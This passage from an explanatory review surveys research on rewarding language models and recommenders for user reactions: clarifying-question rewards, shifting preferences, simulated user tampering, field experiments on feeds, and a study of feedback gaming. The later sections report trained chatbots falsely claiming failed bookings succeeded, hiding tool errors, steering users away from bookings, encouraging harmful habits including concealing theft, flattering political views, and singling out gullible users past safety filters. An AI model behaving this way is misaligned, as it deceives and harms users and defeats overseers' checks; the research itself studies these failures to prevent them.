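None of the four notions sorts all six messages into manipulation and good service. For training, it may be more useful to ask how a message affects the reply's value as evidence. The calendar question draws out something the assistant needs to know, and asking "Did that work?" after every job makes the reply depend more on whether the work succeeded. The other four messages make a favourable reply likely whether or not the work was good. A question can draw out an informative answer and still do harm, for example by prying into private matters, so this test is incomplete, but a reward can measure what it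 tests for.

### Rewarding the question that pays off later

The best argument for rewards that look beyond the next reply is that they can encourage a model to ask before answering. A question doesn't give the user anything by itself, so scoring the message alone tends to favour a confident guess. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. The models they tested asked for it in fewer than 11% of those cases, and larger models did no better.

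Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, designed a reward to correct this. For each message $m$ that the model might send, they simulate how the conversation could continue and score the whole of it:

$$\text{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}\big[R^*(\text{conversation so far},\, m,\, \text{simulated future} \mid \text{user's goal})\big].$$

The score $R^*$ has three parts. The first compares the final result with a reference solution, such as the right answer to a maths problem. The second subtracts a penalty, capped at 1, for the amount of text the user has to read and write. The third is an AI judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as how engaging the conversation was. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulates the user and is given the goal. The simulation runs only a few turns ahead to save compute.

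In one example, a user wants code that splits a text file into words. One answer writes the code and makes up several requirements, such as removing common words. The other asks what the user wants. A reward for immediate helpfulness rates the first answer higher. A score for correct code is zero for both, because the first answer's code is wrong and the second contains no code. Only the reward that accounts for later turns rates the question much higher.

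Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in this way to edit documents, write code and solve maths problems with simulated users. They report that task performance improved by an average of 18.5% over the best baseline, which was usually the same model prompted to ask questions. The absolute gains were small. Maths accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of working code rose from 11% to 13%. Ratings of interactivity rose by 46.3%, which is less surprising because training rewarded it.

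They also ran a study in which 201 paid participants wrote documents with an assistant. With the trained model, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and people finished 10.4% faster than with the original. A participant who used the original complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything."

On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%, but it also asked unnecessarily in 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

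CollabLLM mostly compares its method with rewards that judge a message before the user replies, though it calls those "next-turn rewards." Performance generally improved as the simulation grew from one turn to three, but even the shortest simulation includes a user's reply and the model's following answer. The results therefore support looking ahead but don't directly test a reward based on the very next reply.

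A 2026 successor, *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, uses similar tasks but divides the outcome reward among the turns. Wang, Chen and colleagues, a different team from OpenClaw-RL's, trained a second model to predict a conversation's final outcome and used its scores to set each turn's share. In a maths-tutoring example, a simulated student gave an incomplete problem, and from early in training the largest share went to the tutor's first turn, which dealt with the ambiguity. With one training algorithm, accuracy on these tutoring tasks reached 32.5%, compared with 29.1% when every turn received the same reward and 25.8% before training. Human experts labelled the best and worst turns in 32 conversations, and the method agreed with 48 of the 64 labels, compared with 16 expected by chance.

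Another approach rewards the information itself. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, start with questions that have a known correct answer $y^*$. After the model asks for clarification and a simulated user replies, they calculate

$$\text{gain} = \log P(y^* \mid \text{conversation with the reply}) - \log P(y^* \mid \text{conversation without it}).$$

The probabilities come from a frozen copy of the model. If a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" and the table covers two years, asking "Which period are you asking about?" produces a large gain, while "Could you provide more context?" produces little because the user just repeats the request. A separate term rewards asking when the request is ambiguous and penalises it when the request is clear. The trained model asked about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. When the model being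 trained supplied the probabilities instead of the frozen copy, it asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests.

"You must be relieved it is done" would receive almost no reward under this method, because the user's agreement gives no information about $y^*$. That is an advantage over scoring the user's mood. But the method needs a known answer and a label for ambiguity, which ordinary conversations lack. Zhang and colleagues partly solve this problem by removing details from complete requests, so that they know what is missing, and rewarding questions that recover it. Their trained model recovered missing information on over 88% of vague requests. Neither method rewards asking questions for its own sake, and *Asking What Matters* (2026) shows why that is sensible. Its small model for software tasks learned to ask only questions that mattered and that users could answer, and it matched GPT-5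 with 41% fewer questions.

Nearly all of this training used simulated users who cooperate. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how well the results carry over to people in a study with 283 participants. An assistant trained with a language model playing the user won 51% of comparisons with its untrained version, no better than chance. One trained with a simulator fitted to real users' messages won 58%. CollabLLM was also trained with a role-playing model but still did well with real writers, possibly because its reward also checked the result against a reference. Its success doesn't show that every system trained this way will help real users.

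Training a model to look ahead also doesn't determine which outcome it aims for. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces eight training environments with simulated users. In one, the model earns reward by uncovering what the user wants. In another, it argues against the user's position and succeeds if the user then shows a changed attitude. The same algorithm trains both skills.

### Users whose wishes change

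Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a woman called Alice who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant can follow her original request or the new one. If its training rewards her future satisfaction, it might earn the most reward by soothing her worries about her health until she enjoys the fast food without guilt, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the original request.

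Their model, the *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, extends the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning. The usual version has a state of the world, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Here the reward function depends on $\theta$, the person's state of mind, and the system's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the world. Two states of mind can score the same event differently, so a developer has to choose which $\theta$ to use in the total

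$$\sum_t R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

If one policy is best according to every state of mind that the person could reach, the choice doesn't matter. Otherwise Carroll, Foote and colleagues call the situation *normatively ambiguous*. They compare eight ways to resolve it:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
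| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in early wishes, including bad ones |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Rules out improving on that course, and still allows some unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, on condition that the system leaves their natural course unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
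| Myopic reward | The present person, one step at a time | Still allows quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One state of mind that somebody declares correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | Often allows only inaction |

They liken ordinary training on human ratings to the final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it. Next-turn reward combines the final reward with the myopic version.

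A system rewarded according to a person's initial wishes gains nothing by changing their standards, but it can still harm them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. A system that serves his initial wishes pushes him into poetry and keeps him there however miserable he becomes, because its reward ignores his new state of mind.

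ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable, is their own proposal. A policy qualifies only if the person would rate it at least as highly as having the system do nothing, in every state of mind they could reach. The developer then picks a qualifying policy that no other qualifying policy can improve on for one state of mind without being worse for another. An assistant could still suggest a healthy meal that both the earlier and the later Alice would enjoy. But if the earlier and later versions of a person disagree strongly, as Bob's do once he has been exposed to conspiracy theories, doing nothing may be the only policy that qualifies.

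Carroll, Foote and colleagues also argue that better mathematics alone can't settle the choice. If Bob's conspiracy theories were instead a course of therapy that he dreads beforehand and values afterwards, the numbers could be identical, yet many people would want the system to go ahead. The researchers conclude that developers must either accept a very cautious system or make contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. They are still somewhat hopeful, because people help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

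Kanwal and Tran reply that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so the aim should be to govern it. Their proposed system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being but may consider only policies within certain limits. One limit caps the conflict the system may cause between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. Another requires that the person, looking back at the end, would not much prefer a readily available alternative.

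This avoids the slide into inaction, but the second limit on its own would allow what happened to Bob, who ends up pleased to be a conspiracy theorist. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and on distorted beliefs, and the proposal would have to rely mostly on those to prevent cases like his. Somebody must still decide how to measure each limit and how strict to make it, and these are the kind of judgements that the earlier paper describes as unavoidable. So far the proposal is a sketch without experiments.

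*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests looking at how a preference changed. An AI system should probably follow a later judgement if the person reached it by thinking through all the information, but other changes may deserve to be ignored. This test helps more with beliefs than with wishes. The model's $\theta$ includes both, but in the booking example the user wants a table for four before and after reading the false "all done", and only their belief about the booking changes. The user who knows what happened is clearly the better judge. Alice, however, may have all the facts both times, in which case more information would not settle which request her assistant should follow.

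## What did research on recommender systems find?

Companies trained recommender systems on people's reactions long before they trained chatbots. A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or articles to show each person, and it usually learns from clicks, likes and viewing time, together called *engagement*. What people see today can change what they click on tomorrow, so researchers first studied the influence incentive in these systems. Some built simulations to test whether a system would learn to influence users. Others changed real users' feeds and measured the effect on their opinions.

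### Learners that change their own data

An algorithm's behaviour can change the data it later receives. Krueger and colleagues call this *auto-induced distributional shift*. A recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by getting better at predicting its current users, or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. It might drive some users away, as a news outlet does when inflammatory articles put off its moderate readers, or it might change what the remaining users like. Such shifts aren't always bad. A good collision alarm changes its own data because drivers brake and the crashes it predicted don't happen.

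In a real recommender, it is hard to tell whether a learner exploited such a shift or merely caused one. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tiny problems, which they call unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on code. In each, the learner can do well either in the intended way or by changing the environment.

In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step, and its loss is the squared error:

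$$y_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, s\,\sigma^2), \qquad y_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 1).$$

Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction is zero for each. But the learner's prediction for the second number also sets $s$ for the next step. If it predicts more than 0.5, $s$ becomes 0 and the next first number is exactly zero. Otherwise $s$ is 1. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error now and lowers it by $\sigma^2$ at the next step. A learner that minimizes only its present error should never do this.

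The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---:|---:|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gains the agent half a point now and loses it a full point at the next step. The agent's discount factor is 0, which means it gives future points no weight, so it should defect every time. The researchers want it to defect, because cooperating means giving up half a point now to improve the conditions it will meet later.

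Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added the outer loop mentioned earlier, *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. When the population was large and copying was frequent, the learners often failed, even though each one's own training was still myopic.

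The agents sometimes failed even when the copying happened after every step, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that the outer loop also picks up a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it benefits from the good conditions its last move created. This makes cooperation appear to increase reward.

To check this, they tried Q-learning, a method that estimates an action's value by averaging the rewards that followed it. With a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop, the agent still ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. Because it usually repeats its favourite action, it mostly sees the reward of 0 for repeated cooperation and −½ for repeated defection, and rarely sees the comparison that would show defection to be better. The researchers had to contrive these failures by giving the agent one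 false memory of a bad defection and starting the game as if it had just cooperated. Without that, it always learned to defect.

The failure is rare, but a reward model trained on chat logs could make a similar mistake. Suppose an assistant has won over some users with flattery in earlier conversations that aren't in the reward model's input. The logs will then show warm replies to its flattering messages, and the reward model will overrate those messages.

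Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. If a learner sacrifices reward to improve its environment, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. Context swapping cut failures on both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

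The remedy failed in a slightly more realistic test. In a toy news service with ten types of user and ten types of article, users became more loyal to the service the more they liked the top article, and seeing an article always made them a little more interested in that type. Any recommender would therefore change its users, but the outer loop increased the change. Recommenders with the outer loop became accurate sooner, and both the mix of users and the users' interests changed faster. The audience usually narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, the outer loop caused extra change only among those that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that weak learners couldn't find the incentive.

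Context swapping didn't noticeably affect the amount of change here, and it slowed learning when there was no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues think it doesn't suit this environment, because the copies drift apart and a recommender that has learned about one audience then has to serve another.

### Polarise first, satisfy later

Kasirzadeh and Evans call the polarising strategy described earlier *user tampering*. In their causal model, a recommender has data on clicks but not on the reasons for them. For example, two students might click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest and the other because his friends were in the photographs. Their records would be identical, but the first would be more likely to click on an article about national politics. The model therefore includes the user's real interests as a hidden variable on the path from recommendation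 to click, like the opinions in Everitt and colleagues' example.

In the paper's terms, tampering is *learnable* if the recommender could raise its reward by changing users' preferences. A recommender *exploits* it if its policy differs, in at least one situation, from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Researchers can therefore test whether a system has pursued the incentive by comparing the two policies, at least in a simulation.

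In a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a recommender makes 30 suggestions to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever partisan users see an article from the opposing side, they tend to become more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a 75% chance. The researchers trained a Q-learning system on five such users, setting it to value future clicks almost as much as immediate ones.

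The system showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, although they seldom clicked on them. It showed them left-wing articles for the second half, when they had become more eager for them. Right-wing users got the same sequence with left and right swapped. The centrist user got mostly centrist articles, because nothing in the simulation could polarise a centrist. The same three phases appeared with users who were not included in the system's training.

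A much cruder rule, which recommended sources at random for ten turns and then kept recommending the most successful one, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that training can lead to user tampering even when other policies earn about as much reward. But the comparison is imperfect because the cruder rule also polarises partisan users, who get about three of their ten random recommendations from the opposing side.

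The experiment used a simple form of Q-learning because that method provably approaches the best policy. The results therefore show that tampering earns more reward in the simulation and that a learning algorithm can discover it. They provide little evidence about how readily a commercial system would do so among millions of users and posts.

Their other main claim is that known remedies for reward tampering don't work for recommender systems. In reward tampering, the agent corrupts its own estimate of the correct standard for the reward, but it cannot change the standard itself. Several remedies remove the incentive to corrupt the estimate, but they assume that the hidden standard doesn't affect what the agent observes next. In a recommender, the hidden standard is the user's taste. Recommendations change it, and it determines the next click. Designers could meet the assumption only by hiding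 the user's reactions from the system, which would then have nothing to learn from.

One remedy could, in principle, also apply to training on the user's next reply. The designer models the user's initial preferences and rewards the system for the engagement this model predicts, regardless of what the user later clicks on. But a user who independently develops an interest in politics would keep getting recommendations based on their old preferences. To avoid that, the designer has to estimate how the user's preferences would have changed without the system.

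### Putting a price on the shift

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to use data that platforms already have to estimate how recommenders shift users' preferences. They trained a model on records of what a recommender offered and what people chose. The model predicts a user's next choice by first estimating their current preferences, using an assumed rule for how preferences turn into choices. A designer can then simulate how preferences would develop under a new recommender before anyone uses it.

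Deciding which changes are bad is harder, so the researchers list a few "safe shifts" that they don't expect to be very harmful and flag anything far from them. One is no change at all from the user's initial preferences. The other is the "natural" change, which they approximate by simulating a recommender that picks items at random. If $x_t$ is the item the user chooses under recommender $\pi$ and $u_t$ is a list of numbers describing the user's preferences, the distance is

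$$D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top} u_t^{\pi} - x_t^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

The first product measures how much the user values the item given the preferences the recommender has induced, and the second measures how much the user would value it given the safe preferences. The difference is large when people enjoy what they get only because the recommender has changed their preferences. The penalised training objective adds up the item's value under the induced, initial and natural preferences, weighted equally. In effect, it combines three of the objectives compared in the previous section.

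To test this, the researchers simulated users who gradually adopt whatever tastes their feed is likely to satisfy. The users all start with similar tastes, but people with certain other tastes choose more predictably and are therefore easier to engage. The scores below come from recommenders that trained directly on these simulated users:

| Value of the chosen items under | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon, penalised |
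|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Preferences the recommender induced | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| "Natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender looks best when judged by the preferences its users end up with, which give its items a score of 7.49. By the users' original preferences, the same items score −0.08. With the penalty, the items score 5.28 by the users' current preferences and 6.21 by their original ones, so they suit the original preferences better. (The "distance" from the initial preferences is then negative, which an ordinary distance can't be.) Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is nearly 30%, which a company would certainly notice.

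The myopic recommender also shifted its users, though less, so removing the incentive to change people doesn't stop a recommender from changing them. The shift was probably a side effect, because the recommender got no credit for future clicks. It showed people what they would choose at that moment, and they adapted to what they saw.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with a learned model of the users, as a real platform would have to. The penalty still helped, and the model still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. But for the unpenalised recommender trained on choices simulated by the model, the model's estimate of the sum of the three scores was 7.17, more than double the true figure of 3.36. A designer relying on the model would have chosen the better recommender but badly underestimated the harm done by the other.

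A random feed also only crudely approximates life without a recommender, and the penalty discourages any change that isn't on the safe list, including someone's discovery that they love jazz. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues acknowledge that the list can't be complete and that they designed the environment so that manipulating preferences would increase reward. All of these simulations contain users whose preferences shift in the direction that earns reward. Field experiments give mixed evidence on whether real people's preferences shift that way.

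### Do real feeds change real people?

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed what people saw on its platforms. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports an experiment that replaced the usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with ones showing the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment that cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. The cut had no measurable effect on eight outcomes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims.

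The second result conflicts with a rule in the user-tampering simulation, which assumes that seeing content from outside their own camp drives partisans further apart. These users saw more of such content and did not move further apart. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on studies that had found such an effect, but other field experiments have found the opposite. The tactic their recommender learned may therefore have little effect on many real users.

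However, switching an algorithm off may not reveal the effects it had while on. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more and became more conservative on current issues. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed people's party loyalty or *affective polarisation*, the gap between their feelings towards their own party and the other one.

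The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm introduced people to conservative activists, whom they then followed and kept seeing after leaving the algorithmic feed. This may also be why the Meta experiments found nothing, since their participants had already spent years with the algorithm. There are other possible explanations. Only about 1,200 people in the X study started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it, so they may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

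Experiments that directly change how much hostile content people see have slightly changed affective polarisation. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. People who saw far fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

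*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger and longer test with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. For six months, five alternative rankings promoted content such as reliable news or posts likely to appeal to both parties. Across all five rankings combined, the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other party fell by about 1.5 degrees, and an overall index of polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations. The study found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

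These effects are real but small. In the tampering simulation, a quarter of a 30-article session was enough to change which recommendations worked for the rest of the session. On X, seeing almost none of the most hostile posts for a week changed users' feelings by two degrees on a 100-degree scale.

The evidence on whether rewarding engagement pushes feeds towards divisive content is also mixed. According to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified angry posts by 0.47 standard deviations compared with a chronological feed, and the posts it selected made readers feel worse about their political opponents. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which rankings updated as human participants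 made choices. Rankings that combined personalisation with a reward for engagement produced a more polarised audience than a neutral ranking. The experiment tested the two features together, so it doesn't show which one was responsible.

Piccardi and colleagues, however, found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, and that hiding them did not significantly change how much people used X. Under the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested, daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but rose by 19 on X. If polarising people greatly increased engagement, we would expect a clearer drop in engagement when platforms did less of it. The incentive may well exist, but this evidence suggests it is weaker than the simulations assume.

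These field experiments show that ranking can shift some opinions, but none tested whether a ranking system had learned to change people in order to get more clicks. X's feed might favour conservative activists because users react to them or because the company wants it to, and Gauthier and colleagues note that their results depend on the platform owner's preferences. The only demonstrations of a recommender learning to shift people for reward were in simulations.

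### From feeds to chat

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a loop that feeds and assistants share, in which the system observes a person, infers something about them, adapts what it presents and gets another reaction. They suspect that this loop is tighter in chat because a chatbot can write a new message to fit the user's latest objection, while a feed mostly has to choose among existing posts. Users also tell a chatbot in plain words what they fear or want, and it may remember this in the next session. The same assistant may also help with someone's job, shopping and marriage, so what it learns in one area can shape its influence in another.

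Li, Jiang and Liu call this tightening a hypothesis about what the design makes possible, and they don't claim to have compared the size of the effects. The chat studies they cite don't settle it either. In one four-week experiment on extended chatbot use, the randomly assigned chatbot versions and conversation types had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but their troubles may have caused the heavy use.

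They also distinguish between adapting within a conversation, retrieving stored facts about the user, and changing the model's weights. An assistant can adapt and retrieve facts without being trained on users' replies. Rewarding the model based on the user's next reply also changes its weights, so what worked on one user affects how the model treats others.

The remedies from recommender research apply less well to models trained on the user's next reply than the problem does. A company could imitate context swapping by rotating several models among its users, so that a model that had spent weeks making a user more receptive would not receive the resulting reward. But rotation would not remove the incentive to send messages that get immediate thanks, and next-turn reward mostly reinforces such messages.

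The preference-shift penalty requires an estimate of what the user would have been like without the system's influence. For a feed, a random selection of posts gives a rough estimate, but a chatbot that answered at random would not be a useful comparison. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model can't replace the preference-shift penalty, because it measures changes in the messages, not in the user. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues' measure would also miss the failed booking, because it compares preferences, and in that case the reward comes from a false belief while the user's preferences stay the same.

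Average effects in feed experiments may also be a poor guide to the effects of chat. Li, Jiang and Liu point to a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better mood for some, worse mood for others and little difference for the rest. An average shift of two degrees could likewise reflect large shifts in a few people and almost none in many others. A chatbot that can infer a user's group from the conversation could learn to send the two groups different messages.

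## What do models learn from users and evaluators who can be fooled?

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a chatbot on users' approval would teach it to single out the people who are easiest to influence. They rewarded language models for winning the approval of simulated users, and the models learned to lie about their work and to encourage harmful habits. When only 2% of the users rewarded such encouragement, a model learned to give it to those users and to treat almost everyone else well.

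The researchers call this *feedback gaming*, which means getting good feedback by acting on the person who gives it, without doing the task better. A *gameable* user is one from whom a model can get positive feedback by harmful or deceptive means. The researchers avoid the older term "feedback tampering" because it suggests a deep and lasting change in the user, such as in their values, whereas their models mostly took advantage of what users already wanted or couldn't see.

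### The training loop

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. They imitate the "batch online" cycle of deployment and retraining, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down as the users' feedback. Each round has four steps:

1. The current model holds conversations with simulated users, starting from situations it has not met before.
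2. Another language model takes the user's point of view and rates the assistant's messages from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest play no part in training.
4. An algorithm called KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) makes the approved messages more probable and the rejected ones less probable.

KTO suits this kind of data because it needs only separate examples of good and bad answers, while many methods need two answers to the same request. The researchers repeated the loop until the ratings stopped rising.

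Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied the simulated users' ratings in three of the four settings, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini supplied them in the fourth, where Llama's weren't realistic enough. Williams and colleagues wanted the simulated users to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down directly, but prompted models were very bad at giving feedback only occasionally, as people do.

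The rater's instructions largely determined what training would reward. For conversations about overspending, for example, the rater was told that a gameable user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend." The researchers therefore created the incentive themselves, and the experiment tests whether a simple algorithm would find it using only the variation in the model's own answers, starting from a model whose safety training discouraged the rewarded behavior.

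### Four settings

| Setting | The user's situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to give in to a harmful habit | Support for the habit | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Wants a flight, room, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, change the subject or talk the user out of booking |
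| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Asks a question that reveals a political side | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well except in some cases of action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training went on. With users who could be fooled, the measured rate of harmful answers reached 100% for the most dangerous subjects in therapy conversations. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the theft "a temporary loan" and advised her on how to hide it.

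The action-advice setting is the most artificial. One model estimated how likely the user was to try the risky action after reading the assistant's advice. If the user tried it, the simulated experience was good, and the user rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic.

In the booking setting, the problem can arise with ordinary users, because nobody likes to hear that a booking has failed and none of the users could see the tool's error message. The setting closely resembles the invented example of the restaurant table, and as predicted, training made false reports of success more common.

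However, the setting had no equivalent of message C, the honest success that beat the lie in that calculation. The tool failed every time, so the model could never earn approval by making the booking. The error message also told the assistant not to suggest booking after an error, which discouraged it from offering to try again and may have made talking the user out of the trip an easier step. The experiment therefore shows what behavior training produces when honest work can't succeed, but not how often a model would lie if the tool failed one time in twenty.

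### Two users in a hundred

In the first round of therapy experiments, every simulated user wanted approval for a harmful habit. Many real users would prefer honest advice, so Williams and colleagues split the simulated users into two groups. The app gives the model a profile of each user, presented as notes from earlier conversations. The profiles of gameable users suggested that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The other users' profiles suggested that they were independent, and these users rewarded sound advice.

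When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model encouraged those users' harmful habits and gave the other users appropriate advice. Its behaviour towards gameable users showed little sign of weakening as their share fell.

The share of gameable users matters so little because the formula for ideal training gives the best policy for each conversation separately, regardless of the number of other users. If a profile marks a user as gameable, the best policy for that conversation is the same whether such users make up 2% of the population or all of it. Rarity can still slow learning, because there are fewer examples to train on, but it doesn't change the policy the model eventually learns.

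The argument changes when the model can't be sure who is gameable. Let $q$ be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything in the conversation so far. Suppose encouraging the habit gains $g$ points with a gameable user and loses $l$ points with anyone else. Encouragement then raises the expected reward when

$$q\,g > (1-q)\,l.$$

If the gain and the loss are equal, $q$ has to exceed one half. When 2% of users are gameable, the odds against a given user being gameable are 49 to 1 before any clue is seen, so a clue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest to raise $q$ above one half. A profile line that appears only for gameable users easily meets that condition.

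The clue that identifies gameable users can be arbitrary. In one variant, half the users were gameable, and the profiles differed only in favourite colour, with gameable users liking red and the others blue. The model learned to encourage the users who liked red, and it learned this faster than when the profiles described gullible people. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" made the model more careful at first, so it took longer to learn that encouragement was rewarded.

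Another variant had no profiles, and the opening messages barely distinguished the groups. The model struggled to tell them apart in one-turn conversations but did so easily in two-turn ones, presumably because the user's reply to its first message revealed their group. In a third variant, the researchers gave both groups identical openings, so the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully with 75% of the gameable users and 20% of the others. Williams and colleagues expect these proportions to depend on how common gameable users are, as the inequality implies. A model that is bad at recognising gameable users should become more cautious as they become rarer.

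These results make personalisation harder to defend as a safeguard. A system that remembers its users can serve them better, but it can also use that memory to identify those whose approval is easy to win. Williams and colleagues compare the outcome to a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Attackers usually create backdoors by tampering with the training data, but in this case ordinary user feedback created one.

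### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of user feedback while preventing the harm. They first mixed ordinary safety training into every round, using two public collections of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers. Even when safety data made up 75% of the training data, it didn't reduce the harmful behaviour by much.

The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a longer list of principles, and a five-point scale of harm with a strict threshold. In a fourth version, they kept the rejected conversations and used them as bad examples in training. The filters often reduced harm, but none was best in every case, and combining their strengths didn't reliably help.

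In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from learning to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage the user from booking instead. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment, Carroll gives the example of a user who wants tickets for an international film festival. The assistant doesn't tell the user that the booking tool failed. It says that subtitles can be tiring over several films and suggests trying a shorter film before deciding.

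This kind of influence is harder to catch than the lie. Someone who wrongly believes they have a ticket will find out at the door, but someone who has lost interest in the festival has no false belief to correct. Each sentence in the answer could also be honest advice, so the filter would have to detect that the advice began immediately after an error. The researchers had told the filter that users couldn't see the tool's output and that hiding errors counted as deception, but it still let many of these conversations through.

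In therapy talk and political questions, the filter failed for a different reason. It caught most of the harmful conversations, so they were never used as good examples. The model trained only on borderline cases that the filter classified as harmless, but it still learned to produce harmful conversations consistently. If slightly indulgent answers keep scoring better than slightly firmer ones, the model can learn to be more and more indulgent, until the filter would flag its answers.

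So the filter might have worked better as a check on the finished chatbot. In those two settings, the conversations that passed it were much less harmful than the model's average output, and a company could block the rest before users saw them. But this would have achieved little for booking and action advice, because much of what passed was still harmful.

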